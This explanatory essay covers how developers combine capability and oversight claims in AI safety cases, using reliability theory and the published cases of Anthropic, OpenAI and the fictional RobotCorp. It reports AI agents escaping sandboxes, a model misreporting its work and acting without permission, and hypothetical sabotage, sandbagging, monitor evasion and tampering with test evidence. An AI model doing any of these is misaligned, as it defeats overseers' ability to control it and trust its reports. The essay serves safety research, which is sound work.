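Engineers often handle common causes in redundant equipment with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two components that each fail with probability Q,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the result is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Full independence would give 0.01%. Nearly all the risk comes from the common causes, so a third identical component would hardly reduce it.

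The effect grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. If 1% of each technique's failures have a common cause, the probability is 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times the figure for independence.

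Engineers can estimate β from records of how similar equipment has failed, but AI developers have few such records. The beta-factor model also assumes that the components are alike, whereas an AI model's lack of capability and its monitor are different kinds of safeguard. An assessor can still use the idea by setting aside a probability s for conditions that would make the AI model capable *and* oversight useless, multiplying the probabilities that remain, and adding s to the result. In the original example, suppose such a condition accounts for 1 percentage point of both the 5% and the 2%. The remaining 4% and 1% multiply to 0.04%, so the total is about 1.04%, roughly ten times the 0.1% from multiplying the original figures.

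### A two-channel system in which one channel may be perfect

Multiplication is safe in one type of system even though the failures of its two parts may be related. Littlewood and Rushby studied this type because of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to believe it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran.

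Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The theorem is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails, so every system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on this demand is then the probability that A fails on it and B is imperfect.

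These two conditions are independent once p_A and p_B are known. B's imperfection is the same for every demand, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether A will fail on this one. An actual failure of B on this demand would be different, because it would suggest that the demand was hard and that A was likely to fail too. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing a demand from one urn and a program from another, where neither draw affects the other.

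If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. This figure is conservative because a fault in B might affect only a few of the demands on which A fails.

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, however, and their beliefs about the two may be related. An assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby argue that any such link must come from something the channels have in common. They reserve a probability for it, written here as s, and assume that both channels are useless if it occurs:

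P(system fails) ≤ s + (1 − s) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is no shared fault. With s at 1 in 100,000 and the other figures as before, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends that assessors never claim a lower figure than this for common causes, so better channels alone cannot push the total below it.

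A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo doesn't require the assessor to describe how the beliefs are related. Littlewood and Rushby report its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. This holds however the doubts are related, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the doubts. The rule provides no bound on the failure rate for the remaining 15%, which is a lot of doubt when a failure would be catastrophic.

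Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness. Tests without failures cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails, so they are poor evidence of perfection. They replace it with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability no higher than some tiny number ε. A reactor channel that faces two demands a year for 50 years has about a 99% chance of never failing if ε is 1 in 10,000. If p_B now means the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

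P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

With the earlier figures for p_A and p_B and this ε, the bound is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the original. Quasi-perfection should be easier to establish than perfection, so p_B may be lower. But ε has to be very small for the bound to be useful.

### Which AI safeguards could qualify

Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex channel, which is closer to how companies oversee AI agents. The monitor must be simple enough that someone could believe it is perfect. A monitor built on a language model is known to miss some attacks, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and multiplying by that probability does not lower the estimated chance of joint failure. The same is true of human reviewers and activation probes.

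The best candidates are forms of containment. A computer with no network hardware cannot send data over a network. A small permission check that blocks agents from altering released code might be simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically. RobotCorp could mechanically limit the force its robots exert. An ordinary software sandbox is a weaker candidate because it depends on far more code, and OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July.

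A safeguard can work exactly as designed and still fail because its rule is wrong. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines flight treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Similarly, a filter that blocks direct connections to every forbidden internet address will not stop an agent from reaching one through a permitted server.

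The theorem does not extend to capability and oversight, because the independence step of its proof would fail. "The model is incapable" does resemble a claim of perfection, since an incapable model never succeeds on any attempt, so P(C) could take the place of p_B and the monitor's miss rate the place of p_A. But while a fault in a reactor's backup channel does not change how often the main channel fails, a capable model produces actions that are harder for the monitor to recognise. It may also choose the actions it expects the monitor to miss, whereas the demands on a reactor are not chosen to exploit its weaker channel. The developer would therefore still have to estimate P(F | C), the monitor's miss rate against a capable model that is trying to evade it.

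The theorem is more useful for combining a fallible monitor with simple containment, because a hole in the containment does not normally affect how well the monitor recognises an attack. However, the monitor must keep working after the agent gets out. If the hole lets the agent reach machines that nobody watches, it also raises the monitor's miss rate, and the developer cannot multiply the two probabilities.

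### Common causes that link capability and oversight

The strongest link is that causing harm and escaping oversight often require the same skills. A model that can break into a bank's servers may also be able to break into the server that runs its monitor. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and also harder to monitor.

Dung and Mai found a similar pattern among methods for making models safe. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. They judged four of the methods vulnerable to extreme or sudden growth in capability, and six vulnerable to a model generalising dangerously from its safety training. They call their analysis exploratory and did not consider monitoring.

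Separate teams and separate computers do little to weaken this link, because it comes from the model itself. Safeguards that do not have to outwit the model, such as running it without a network connection, help more. For monitors, the developer has to instruct the most capable model available to evade detection, measure the miss rate, and repeat the test for each new model.

Shared test methods also link the two estimates. A model that recognises tests might sandbag the capability tests and make clumsy, easily detected attacks in the trials of the monitor. The estimates of P(C) and P(F) would then both be too low. Giving the two sets of tests to different teams guards against one team's blind spots, but separate teams can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did even though they worked at separate universities.

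Using different kinds of evidence is more promising. A developer could assess capability by training the model on the harmful tasks, and assess oversight by replaying incidents that nobody staged. A model might defeat both assessments, but it would need a different strategy for each.

Monitors built from similar models may also share blind spots with the agent or with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and two other studies found substantial overlap in what models get wrong:

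- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

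Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the failures of stronger models were less like those of other models. This disagrees with *Correlated Errors*, which may partly be because the two papers used different measures. Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same test, while *Correlated Errors* counted how often two models that were both wrong gave the same answer. None of these results comes from monitors looking for sabotage, so it remains unclear whether strong monitors from different developers share more blind spots than weak ones.

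Mixing models does help. When Nogueira and colleagues combined three programs by majority vote, programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures were independent, compared with 27% for programs from a single model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. A company that uses its agent's own model as the monitor, with different instructions, therefore probably gains little diversity.

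A monitor based on the same model as the agent is as skilful as the agent, but it may share the agent's blind spots or even collude with it. A weaker model from another company may have different blind spots, but a skilful agent can deceive it more easily. Using both is sensible if the developer measures how often both monitors miss the same attack, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

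Engineers can do more about shared infrastructure than about the other links. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels independently, but its alarm still depended on the fuel computers, because the aircraft's warning computer ignored the alarm unless both of them had failed.

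An AI monitor can have the same weakness. If it runs under the same account as the agent, the agent may be able to change its settings. A company can put the monitor on separate machines, under accounts that the agent cannot use, and have the agent stop automatically whenever the monitor stops responding. Engineers can check each arrangement by inspecting it and by deliberately breaking parts of the system. Some shared parts will remain, such as the cloud provider or an administrator with access to both the agent and the monitor, and the reserved probability s has to cover failures of those parts.

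RobotCorp's limit for harm from scheming is 1 in 40,000. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is capable, and it makes one attempt, oversight can fail against a capable agent at most once in 2,000 attempts. To support that rate with 95% confidence, oversight would have to catch about 6,000 independent planted attacks without a miss, all as skilful as a capable agent's own. Reserving 1 in 100,000 for common causes, as Littlewood and Rushby suggest for a well-designed two-channel system, would use up 40% of the limit. If RobotCorp had no sufficiently capable attacker to test against, it would have to assume that oversight always fails against a capable agent, and the risk would be the full 5%.

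## How do published safety cases combine the two claims?

Developers who publish safety cases seldom calculate the probability of a joint failure. They usually rely mainly on one claim and add other safeguards in case it is wrong. Readers can compare these cases by asking which claim the conclusion depends on and what would still prevent the harm if that claim were false. They cannot answer these questions from a case's label alone. Google DeepMind's inability case, for example, relied on ordinary human oversight.

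### Anthropic's sketches and pilot report

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future model. It offered them as hypothetical examples for others to criticise, not as company policy. The developer in the sketches cannot rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe. It also cannot rule out that the model could sabotage the developer's own safety work, in any of three ways:

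- If people throughout a company use the model, it could bring about a bad decision through many small acts, such as planting subtle flaws in software or misdescribing the results of experiments.
- It could hide its abilities or motives during tests and act on them after deployment.
- It could undermine oversight while the company is using it to grade tests or monitor other models.

Such a model could distort the tests that the developer normally uses to measure its abilities and motives. Anthropic therefore looked for arguments that would hold even if the model tried to undermine them. One sketch relies on interpretability (examining the model's internal workings), one on control, and one on an analysis of the incentives that training gave the model. Control cases in general assume a hostile model and rely on tests in which the safeguards withstand it. Anthropic separated the three approaches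 for clarity but expected a real case to combine them.

In the interpretability sketch, the developer uses dictionary learning to break the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Staff look for features connected with concepts such as deception and secret agendas, with help from a weaker model that showed no sign of sabotage abilities in tests. They treat a feature for deception as a moderate concern, because a single instance of deception seldom does much harm. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is a high concern, and the system ends the session whenever that feature activates. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

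To check this detector, the developer studies three models that represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. In the imagined results, features of concern activate every time these models misbehave, and switching the features off prevents the misbehaviour. The second result suggests that the features help cause the misbehaviour rather than merely accompany it.

The sketch also includes a test for sandbagging. The developer first finds features related to whether the model treats a statement as true. It then tells the model either that it is being tested or that it is talking to a real person with nobody watching, and adjusts those features. The adjustment is meant to make the model believe what it is told. A sandbagging model should then score higher when it believes nobody is testing it. If the scores are about the same, the developer has some reason to trust its capability tests again.

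This sketch relies mainly on the oversight claim, and in particular on the features found by dictionary learning. If dictionary learning failed to capture how the model plans sabotage, the monitor would miss the sabotage. The same failure could also make the evidence about capability misleading, because the developer uses features to test for sandbagging too.

The other safeguards in the sketch would be much less effective against subtle sabotage. A filter checks every output for overtly harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer also reads transcripts of failed tests, trains the model on the tests where possible, and checks whether scores drop suddenly as models get larger. These precautions make sandbagging harder, but they would not stop a model from quietly planting flaws in software.

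The sketch also contains an inability claim. The developer never uses the features in training, so the model gets no reward for suppressing them. The developer argues that without this reward, the model would need abilities far beyond what is plausible to work out how to manipulate its own internal activity. The oversight claim therefore depends on a capability claim, the reverse of Google DeepMind's case. This capability claim is much narrower than "the model cannot cause severe harm" and is probably easier to defend. But it concerns the model's ability to defeat oversight, and the developer would have to re-examine it for every stronger model.

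All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic assumed that the experiments would turn out well. It set no limit on acceptable risk and gave no probabilities. Anthropic thought that none of the three sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage and that a complete case could run to hundreds of pages.

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* concerned a real model and gave more weight to the capability claim. Its assessment of the model's goals also depended partly on the model being bad at deception. If the model were better at deception than Anthropic thought, the capability claim would fail and the evidence about goals would be less trustworthy. Evidence about goals that did not depend on weak deception would therefore strengthen the case more than further tests of the same kind.

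According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy called for an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The policy did not specify which claim the case should mainly rely on, so Anthropic could meet this requirement with arguments about capability, oversight or the model's goals.

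### RobotCorp's attempt to reuse an inability case

Barrett and colleagues chose their scenario partly because Google DeepMind's case was available as a component that a customer might reuse. The fictional customer, RobotCorp, could take Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini and add its own argument about robots. They abandoned this plan when they realised that the component depended on oversight inside Google. They withdrew the assurance about oversight that their draft had inherited and developed a separate argument about how RobotCorp would oversee the agent's code.

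The target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm stayed the same, but the argument now relies more on controls that RobotCorp would have to run itself. The draft assumes the agent is misaligned, so the argument cannot rely on the agent's good intentions. If the code monitoring failed, the proposed physical controls on the robots might still prevent an injury, but they might not if the agent had helped write the software for those controls. They would not prevent another harm covered by the same target, a loss of more than $10 million caused through the company's computer systems.

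Any company that builds a product on somebody else's model will face the same problem. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from component safety cases for general-purpose models, but that the leading developers do not provide them. A useful component case would have to list the conditions it assumes, including the model's version, tools and oversight, so that the customer could check whether its own setting met them.

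The trial also showed that attacks on the assurance infrastructure, the systems that produce and store the evidence for the case, can lead to harm. For example, an agent with access to the test software could alter the results without touching any product code. The monitor might then seem to catch more sabotage than it does, and the agent might seem less capable than it is. Barrett and colleagues' finding is a strong reason for a company to keep the evidence for both claims on systems the agent cannot change.

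Their larger concern was that a safety case can look convincing when nobody responsible for the decision understands it. Pressure to decide quickly makes this more likely, and so does the use of AI to draft documents. They propose checking four things about the understanding behind a case:

- **Internal coherence:** the argument is logically valid and supports its top claim with enough confidence.
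- **Tethering:** the argument rests on evidence and fact.
- **Felicitous falsehoods:** the simplifications in the argument are true enough for the decision.
- **External coherence:** the case agrees with what outside sources have established, or explains why it does not.

The draft's assumption that the agent will attempt sabotage is false but useful, because it errs on the side of caution. The draft also assumed that Google's oversight would come with the model, a simplification that made the agent look safer than it was.

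The decision-maker would also write down what they do and do not understand, and take tests of whether they can explain the case, reason from it, predict with it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but did not give them to anyone. When they tried the method, it led them to change the proposed system, the argument and the decision. This is good evidence that the method finds problems, but it is not known whether it leads to safer decisions.

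### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Anthropic's sketches and RobotCorp's draft both support decisions about deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is about whether to continue training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly answers the objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI developers begin their safety cases too late. It also reflects OpenAI's experience that summer and autumn, when its agents escaped from test and training environments.

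The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model inside the company or by the public. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover three kinds of technical safeguard: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training makes the model less likely to attempt harm, while containment and monitoring are forms of oversight. None of the three is a claim that the model is incapable of harm. Such a claim would be a poor foundation here, because the training run is meant to make the model more capable and would undermine the claim if it succeeded.

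For alignment, the main concern is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents review the training data for tasks that reward cheating. It also recommends that developers adjust the automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and keep those graders from seeing the model's written reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Finally, it recommends that developers track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking progress.

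To test containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model in training, to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it, and every service the model could reach, including apparently harmless ones such as a stored copy of web pages. This tests containment against an attacker of roughly the right ability, which the previous section identified as the most important missing evidence. However, the model that finishes the run may be more capable than the checkpoint, and a checkpoint might withhold the best escape route in order to use it later. Using a checkpoint as an attacker is also dangerous, so OpenAI asks for a safety analysis first.

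The monitoring guidelines call for a live system that catches as much misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert before a deadline, the affected run should pause automatically. An absent or overloaded employee would then delay training instead of causing oversight to fail. But the rule does not help when someone acknowledges an alert and then hesitates, as happened in the September escape. OpenAI's August rule is better suited to that problem because it sets a deadline for the decision itself.

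The guidelines also specify who should examine the argument. A member of another team should write a dissent that looks for flaws in the documentation and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. Several senior leaders then review the case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can stop the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors should get enough access to check that it is true.

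The dissent is probably the most valuable of these measures. It gives somebody the job of finding defeaters, as the outside reviewers did for Google DeepMind's case, and it happens before the run continues. The vetoes add less protection than the same number of independent checks would. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a flaw, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. In practice they read the same documentation, work for the same company and face the same commercial pressure, so if one missed a flaw, the others could easily miss it too.

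According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants its training process to make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. The company could then remove the effects. Without such records, stopping a run would not undo the harm, because a flaw in one model could pass to its successors through their training data.

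### How far the guidelines are from a full safety case

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and does not claim to have written a full one. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The guidelines describe practices that a safety case should include. To turn these practices into a safety case, a developer would still have to choose a tolerable level of risk for a particular run and argue that the practices keep the risk below it.

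In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but does not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about "the enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists the risks it knows and treats the list as complete. He would also count intended or attempted misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

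His point about attempts is strong. In the fault tree for RobotCorp, an attempt is one of the conditions for harm, and a blocked attempt shows that this condition is present. A company that investigated only successful attacks would ignore most of its evidence about the model's propensity. It would also have fewer chances to discover that it had stopped an attack by luck.

Raj reports that Control Room has required an approved safety case for agentic research jobs since November. This makes it harder to start risky work without any argument for its safety. But the name "safety case" can mislead, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had described safety cases as something it was still working towards. Approval shows that a document passed the company's process, and outsiders cannot judge from that how strong the argument is.

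### OpenAI's changing balance of safeguards

OpenAI's November account of risk management describes how its reliance on different safeguards changes as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The model must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

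| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that carry most of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes on computers cut off from the live internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | More of the internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' tools and data, including their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

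At every stage, OpenAI treats the model as capable of serious harm. During research, the argument depends mainly on oversight. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it restricts what the model can reach. It also has teams of its strongest models try to get onto the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. Monitoring is still in place if containment fails.

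After a model leaves the sandbox, the safety case relies much less on oversight and much more on the model's low propensity to cause harm. This is hard to avoid, since an agent needs access to a company's code to work on it. However, propensity is the hardest condition to test, and the developer comes to rely on it most just as the model gains more opportunities to cause harm. Sandbox tests may be weak evidence of how a model will behave with an employee's accounts and a working internet connection. Internal use provides better evidence, which OpenAI can collect before public release.

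If the alignment claim proved false during internal use, real-time monitoring could still catch the misbehaviour. Less protection would remain after public release, when OpenAI often leaves it to the customer to respond to misbehaviour.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September shows the staged approach stopping a release. OpenAI cancelled it because the model had become worse in two respects. According to thezvi, who quotes a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside services when this might be unsafe. If release depends on alignment, a decline in alignment is enough reason to stop. The decision is also evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect at least some kinds of decline, though it cannot show how many they miss.

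OpenAI's documents do not all cover the same stages. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning. The safety and security processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models. They apply to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A reader who combined the two documents could easily make the mistake about scope described earlier and conclude that every setting had a safety case. The November account covers internal use more fully, but only describes the company's practice.

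### What the outside assessors will examine

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its safeguards from inside the company. It intends their work to complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

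The remaining organisation, Apollo Research, will assess four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes them from the announcement. "Subversion" means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Propensity |
| Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | Propensity |
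| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Propensity |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Oversight |

None of the four claims is that the model could not subvert its developers if it tried. This fits the November account, in which the argument does not rely on capability. The claim about past behaviour depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record from internal use is good evidence only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt. If Apollo found that models could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, both claims would be in doubt.

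Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi considers the assessors credible, but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

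Even with these restrictions, the assessors will see evidence that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did not have, including checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. This evidence should help them judge whether the claims are true as well as whether the argument is sound.

### How long a case stays valid

A safety case describes a system at a particular time, so it needs an expiry date or some other way of becoming invalid. RobotCorp's top claim lasts for three months. A short claim window limits how long the developer's assumptions must hold, but it does not reduce the total risk. If the company renewed the claim every quarter and the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 each time, the total would be about 1 in 2,500 over a year and 1 in 500 over five years.

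Barrett and colleagues discuss three challenges of timing for the claim that RobotCorp could take the agent out of service:

- **Response time:** some time passes between detecting a problem and stopping the agent, and the agent may do damage in that time.
- **Growth in capability:** the agent may become more capable before the claim window ends.
- **Shipped products:** code that the agent wrote may already be in robots that customers are using.

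Shipped products can still pose a risk after a claim window ends. Suppose RobotCorp discovers in the tenth week that its monitor has been missing a type of sabotage since the start. Taking the agent out of service would not remove any sabotage from code it had already merged. If the agent had merged 200 changes a week, the company would have to re-examine about 2,000 changes and might have to recall robots.

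OpenAI has also committed under European Union rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk. These extra conditions are necessary because six months is a long time at the current pace of development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and had tested and rejected a successor by the end of that month.

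A change to one part of a system does not make all the evidence out of date. The table suggests what a developer would need to check first after some common changes.

| Change | Evidence to renew first |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Capability tests, and trials of the monitor against the new model |
| A new tool or permission | Tests of the whole agent with the tool, and the inventory of monitored activity |
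| A new version of the monitor | Planted attacks and response drills |
| A newly discovered hole in a sandbox | The containment claim for every job that uses the sandbox |

Developers can easily forget that a new model requires new evidence about the monitor, because the monitor itself hasn't changed. RobotCorp's rule of revalidating after every change guards against this. But it also makes updates expensive, which gives the company a reason to describe a change as too small to count. The safety case therefore has to define in advance what counts as a change.

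Some events should stop the work immediately. In Anthropic's interpretability sketch, repeated signs of harmful intent would end the use of the model. OpenAI's guidelines include an automatic pause for unanswered alerts. 卜 reports that the guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability. This trigger is the most demanding because it applies before the model has done anything wrong. To follow this rule, OpenAI needs to know which safety cases depend on which safeguards. Finding the affected jobs should be easier now that every agentic research job at OpenAI has to be linked to a safety case.

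OpenAI's actual pauses in 2026 mostly came after something had gone wrong. After the July attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use internet-connected tools. It later restored a more restricted way of running code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. In August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for environment upgrades. After the escape in September, IT之家 reports, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

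A developer also needs a rule for ending a pause. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to check its safeguards. This is a sensible way to find faults with less compute. But if the smaller runs produce weaker models, the checks show only that the safeguards work against those models. The developer would still need to repeat the checks as the large run progressed.

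Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed tying such checks to capability across the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, the requirements would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. The proposal has the conditional form discussed earlier, and it leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

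The proposal depends on measuring capability well enough to tell when a model is about to cross a threshold. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations also missed those improvements, a model could become considerably more dangerous without triggering a new review, and its developer would keep relying on a safety case written for a weaker system.

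## Can a safety case show which component failed?

A safety case arguing that "the system is incapable or overseen" cannot by itself show which of the two claims is preventing the harm, or which one failed. What the developer can conclude depends on whether the harm occurred and, if so, how.

- **The harm occurs by the route the case foresaw.** Both the capability claim and the oversight claim were false in that setting.
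- **No harm occurs.** At least one of the claims may be true, but the record does not reveal which.
- **The harm occurs by a route that needed neither condition.** Both claims may be true, and the developer broke the hazard down incorrectly.

RobotCorp's safety case describes a possible injury in which the agent writes a sabotaged change and it reaches a robot without being blocked. If investigators trace an injury to such a change, they know that the agent was capable of sabotage and that oversight failed, but they still have to find out which part of oversight failed.

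*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives an example of harm by another route. An engineer gives an AI tool broad access to fix a security flaw urgently. The tool writes a patch that passes every test but contains a subtle new weakness, which outsiders later exploit at scale. If this happened at RobotCorp, the agent might be incapable of deliberate sabotage, and a monitor that looks for sabotage might be working correctly. Testing either again would not help, so RobotCorp would have to add a branch to its fault tree.

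After an injury, investigators know that the safety case's conclusion was false. Until they trace how the injury happened, they don't know whether the two claims were false or the case was wrong to break its conclusion down into those claims.

### What a quiet period shows

Suppose a system attempts harm whenever it can. An assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is incapable and, independently, a 50% chance that oversight is effective (it would stop every attempt). Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%.

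Several months then pass without harm. The assessor can rule out the combination of a capable system and ineffective oversight, because it would have led to harm. The other three combinations are still equally likely, so each now has a probability of one third. The system is incapable in two of them, and oversight is effective in two of them. Confidence in each claim has therefore risen from one half to two thirds:

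P(incapable | no harm) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3.

The two claims are no longer independent. If the system is capable, oversight must be effective, since nothing else could have prevented the harm. If the system is incapable, oversight still has a 50% chance of being effective. Each claim now has a one in three chance of being false, and an assessor who multiplied these chances would report a one in nine risk of joint failure, even though the quiet period has ruled it out.

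That mistake is harmless, but the same dependence can make a company overconfident. Suppose new tests show that the system was incapable all along. Confidence in oversight then falls back to 50%, because oversight had nothing to stop. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If the company then installs a model that is certainly capable, the chance of a joint failure is one half. A company that kept using the two-thirds figure for oversight would estimate it at one third.

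Waiting longer doesn't help in this example. The first few months without harm ruled out the only combination that leads to harm, so ten more years without harm would leave the probability of each claim at two thirds.

The assessor must also be sure that the period really was quiet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions two ways a run of tests without failures can mislead. The test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or the method of checking results may overlook failures. Similarly, the agent may have had no opportunity to do harm in those months, or its sabotage may already be inside robots that have not yet malfunctioned.

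### What a log of blocked attempts adds

A log of blocked attempts would settle the question in this example. If the log contains an attempt, the system is capable and oversight worked. If the log is empty, a system that attempts harm whenever it can must have been unable to attempt it.

In practice, the assessor does not know whether the system would attempt harm. Suppose there is an independent 50% chance that it would not, even if it could. There are now eight combinations, and a quiet period rules out only the one in which the system is capable, would attempt harm and has no effective oversight. The table shows how the probabilities change, assuming that only a capable system makes attempts and that the log records every attempt that oversight blocks.

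| What the assessor knows | Incapable | Would not attempt harm | Oversight effective | Capable without effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| No harm occurred | 57% | 57% | 57% | 14% |
| No harm, and the log is empty | 67% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| No harm, and the log contains a blocked attempt | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

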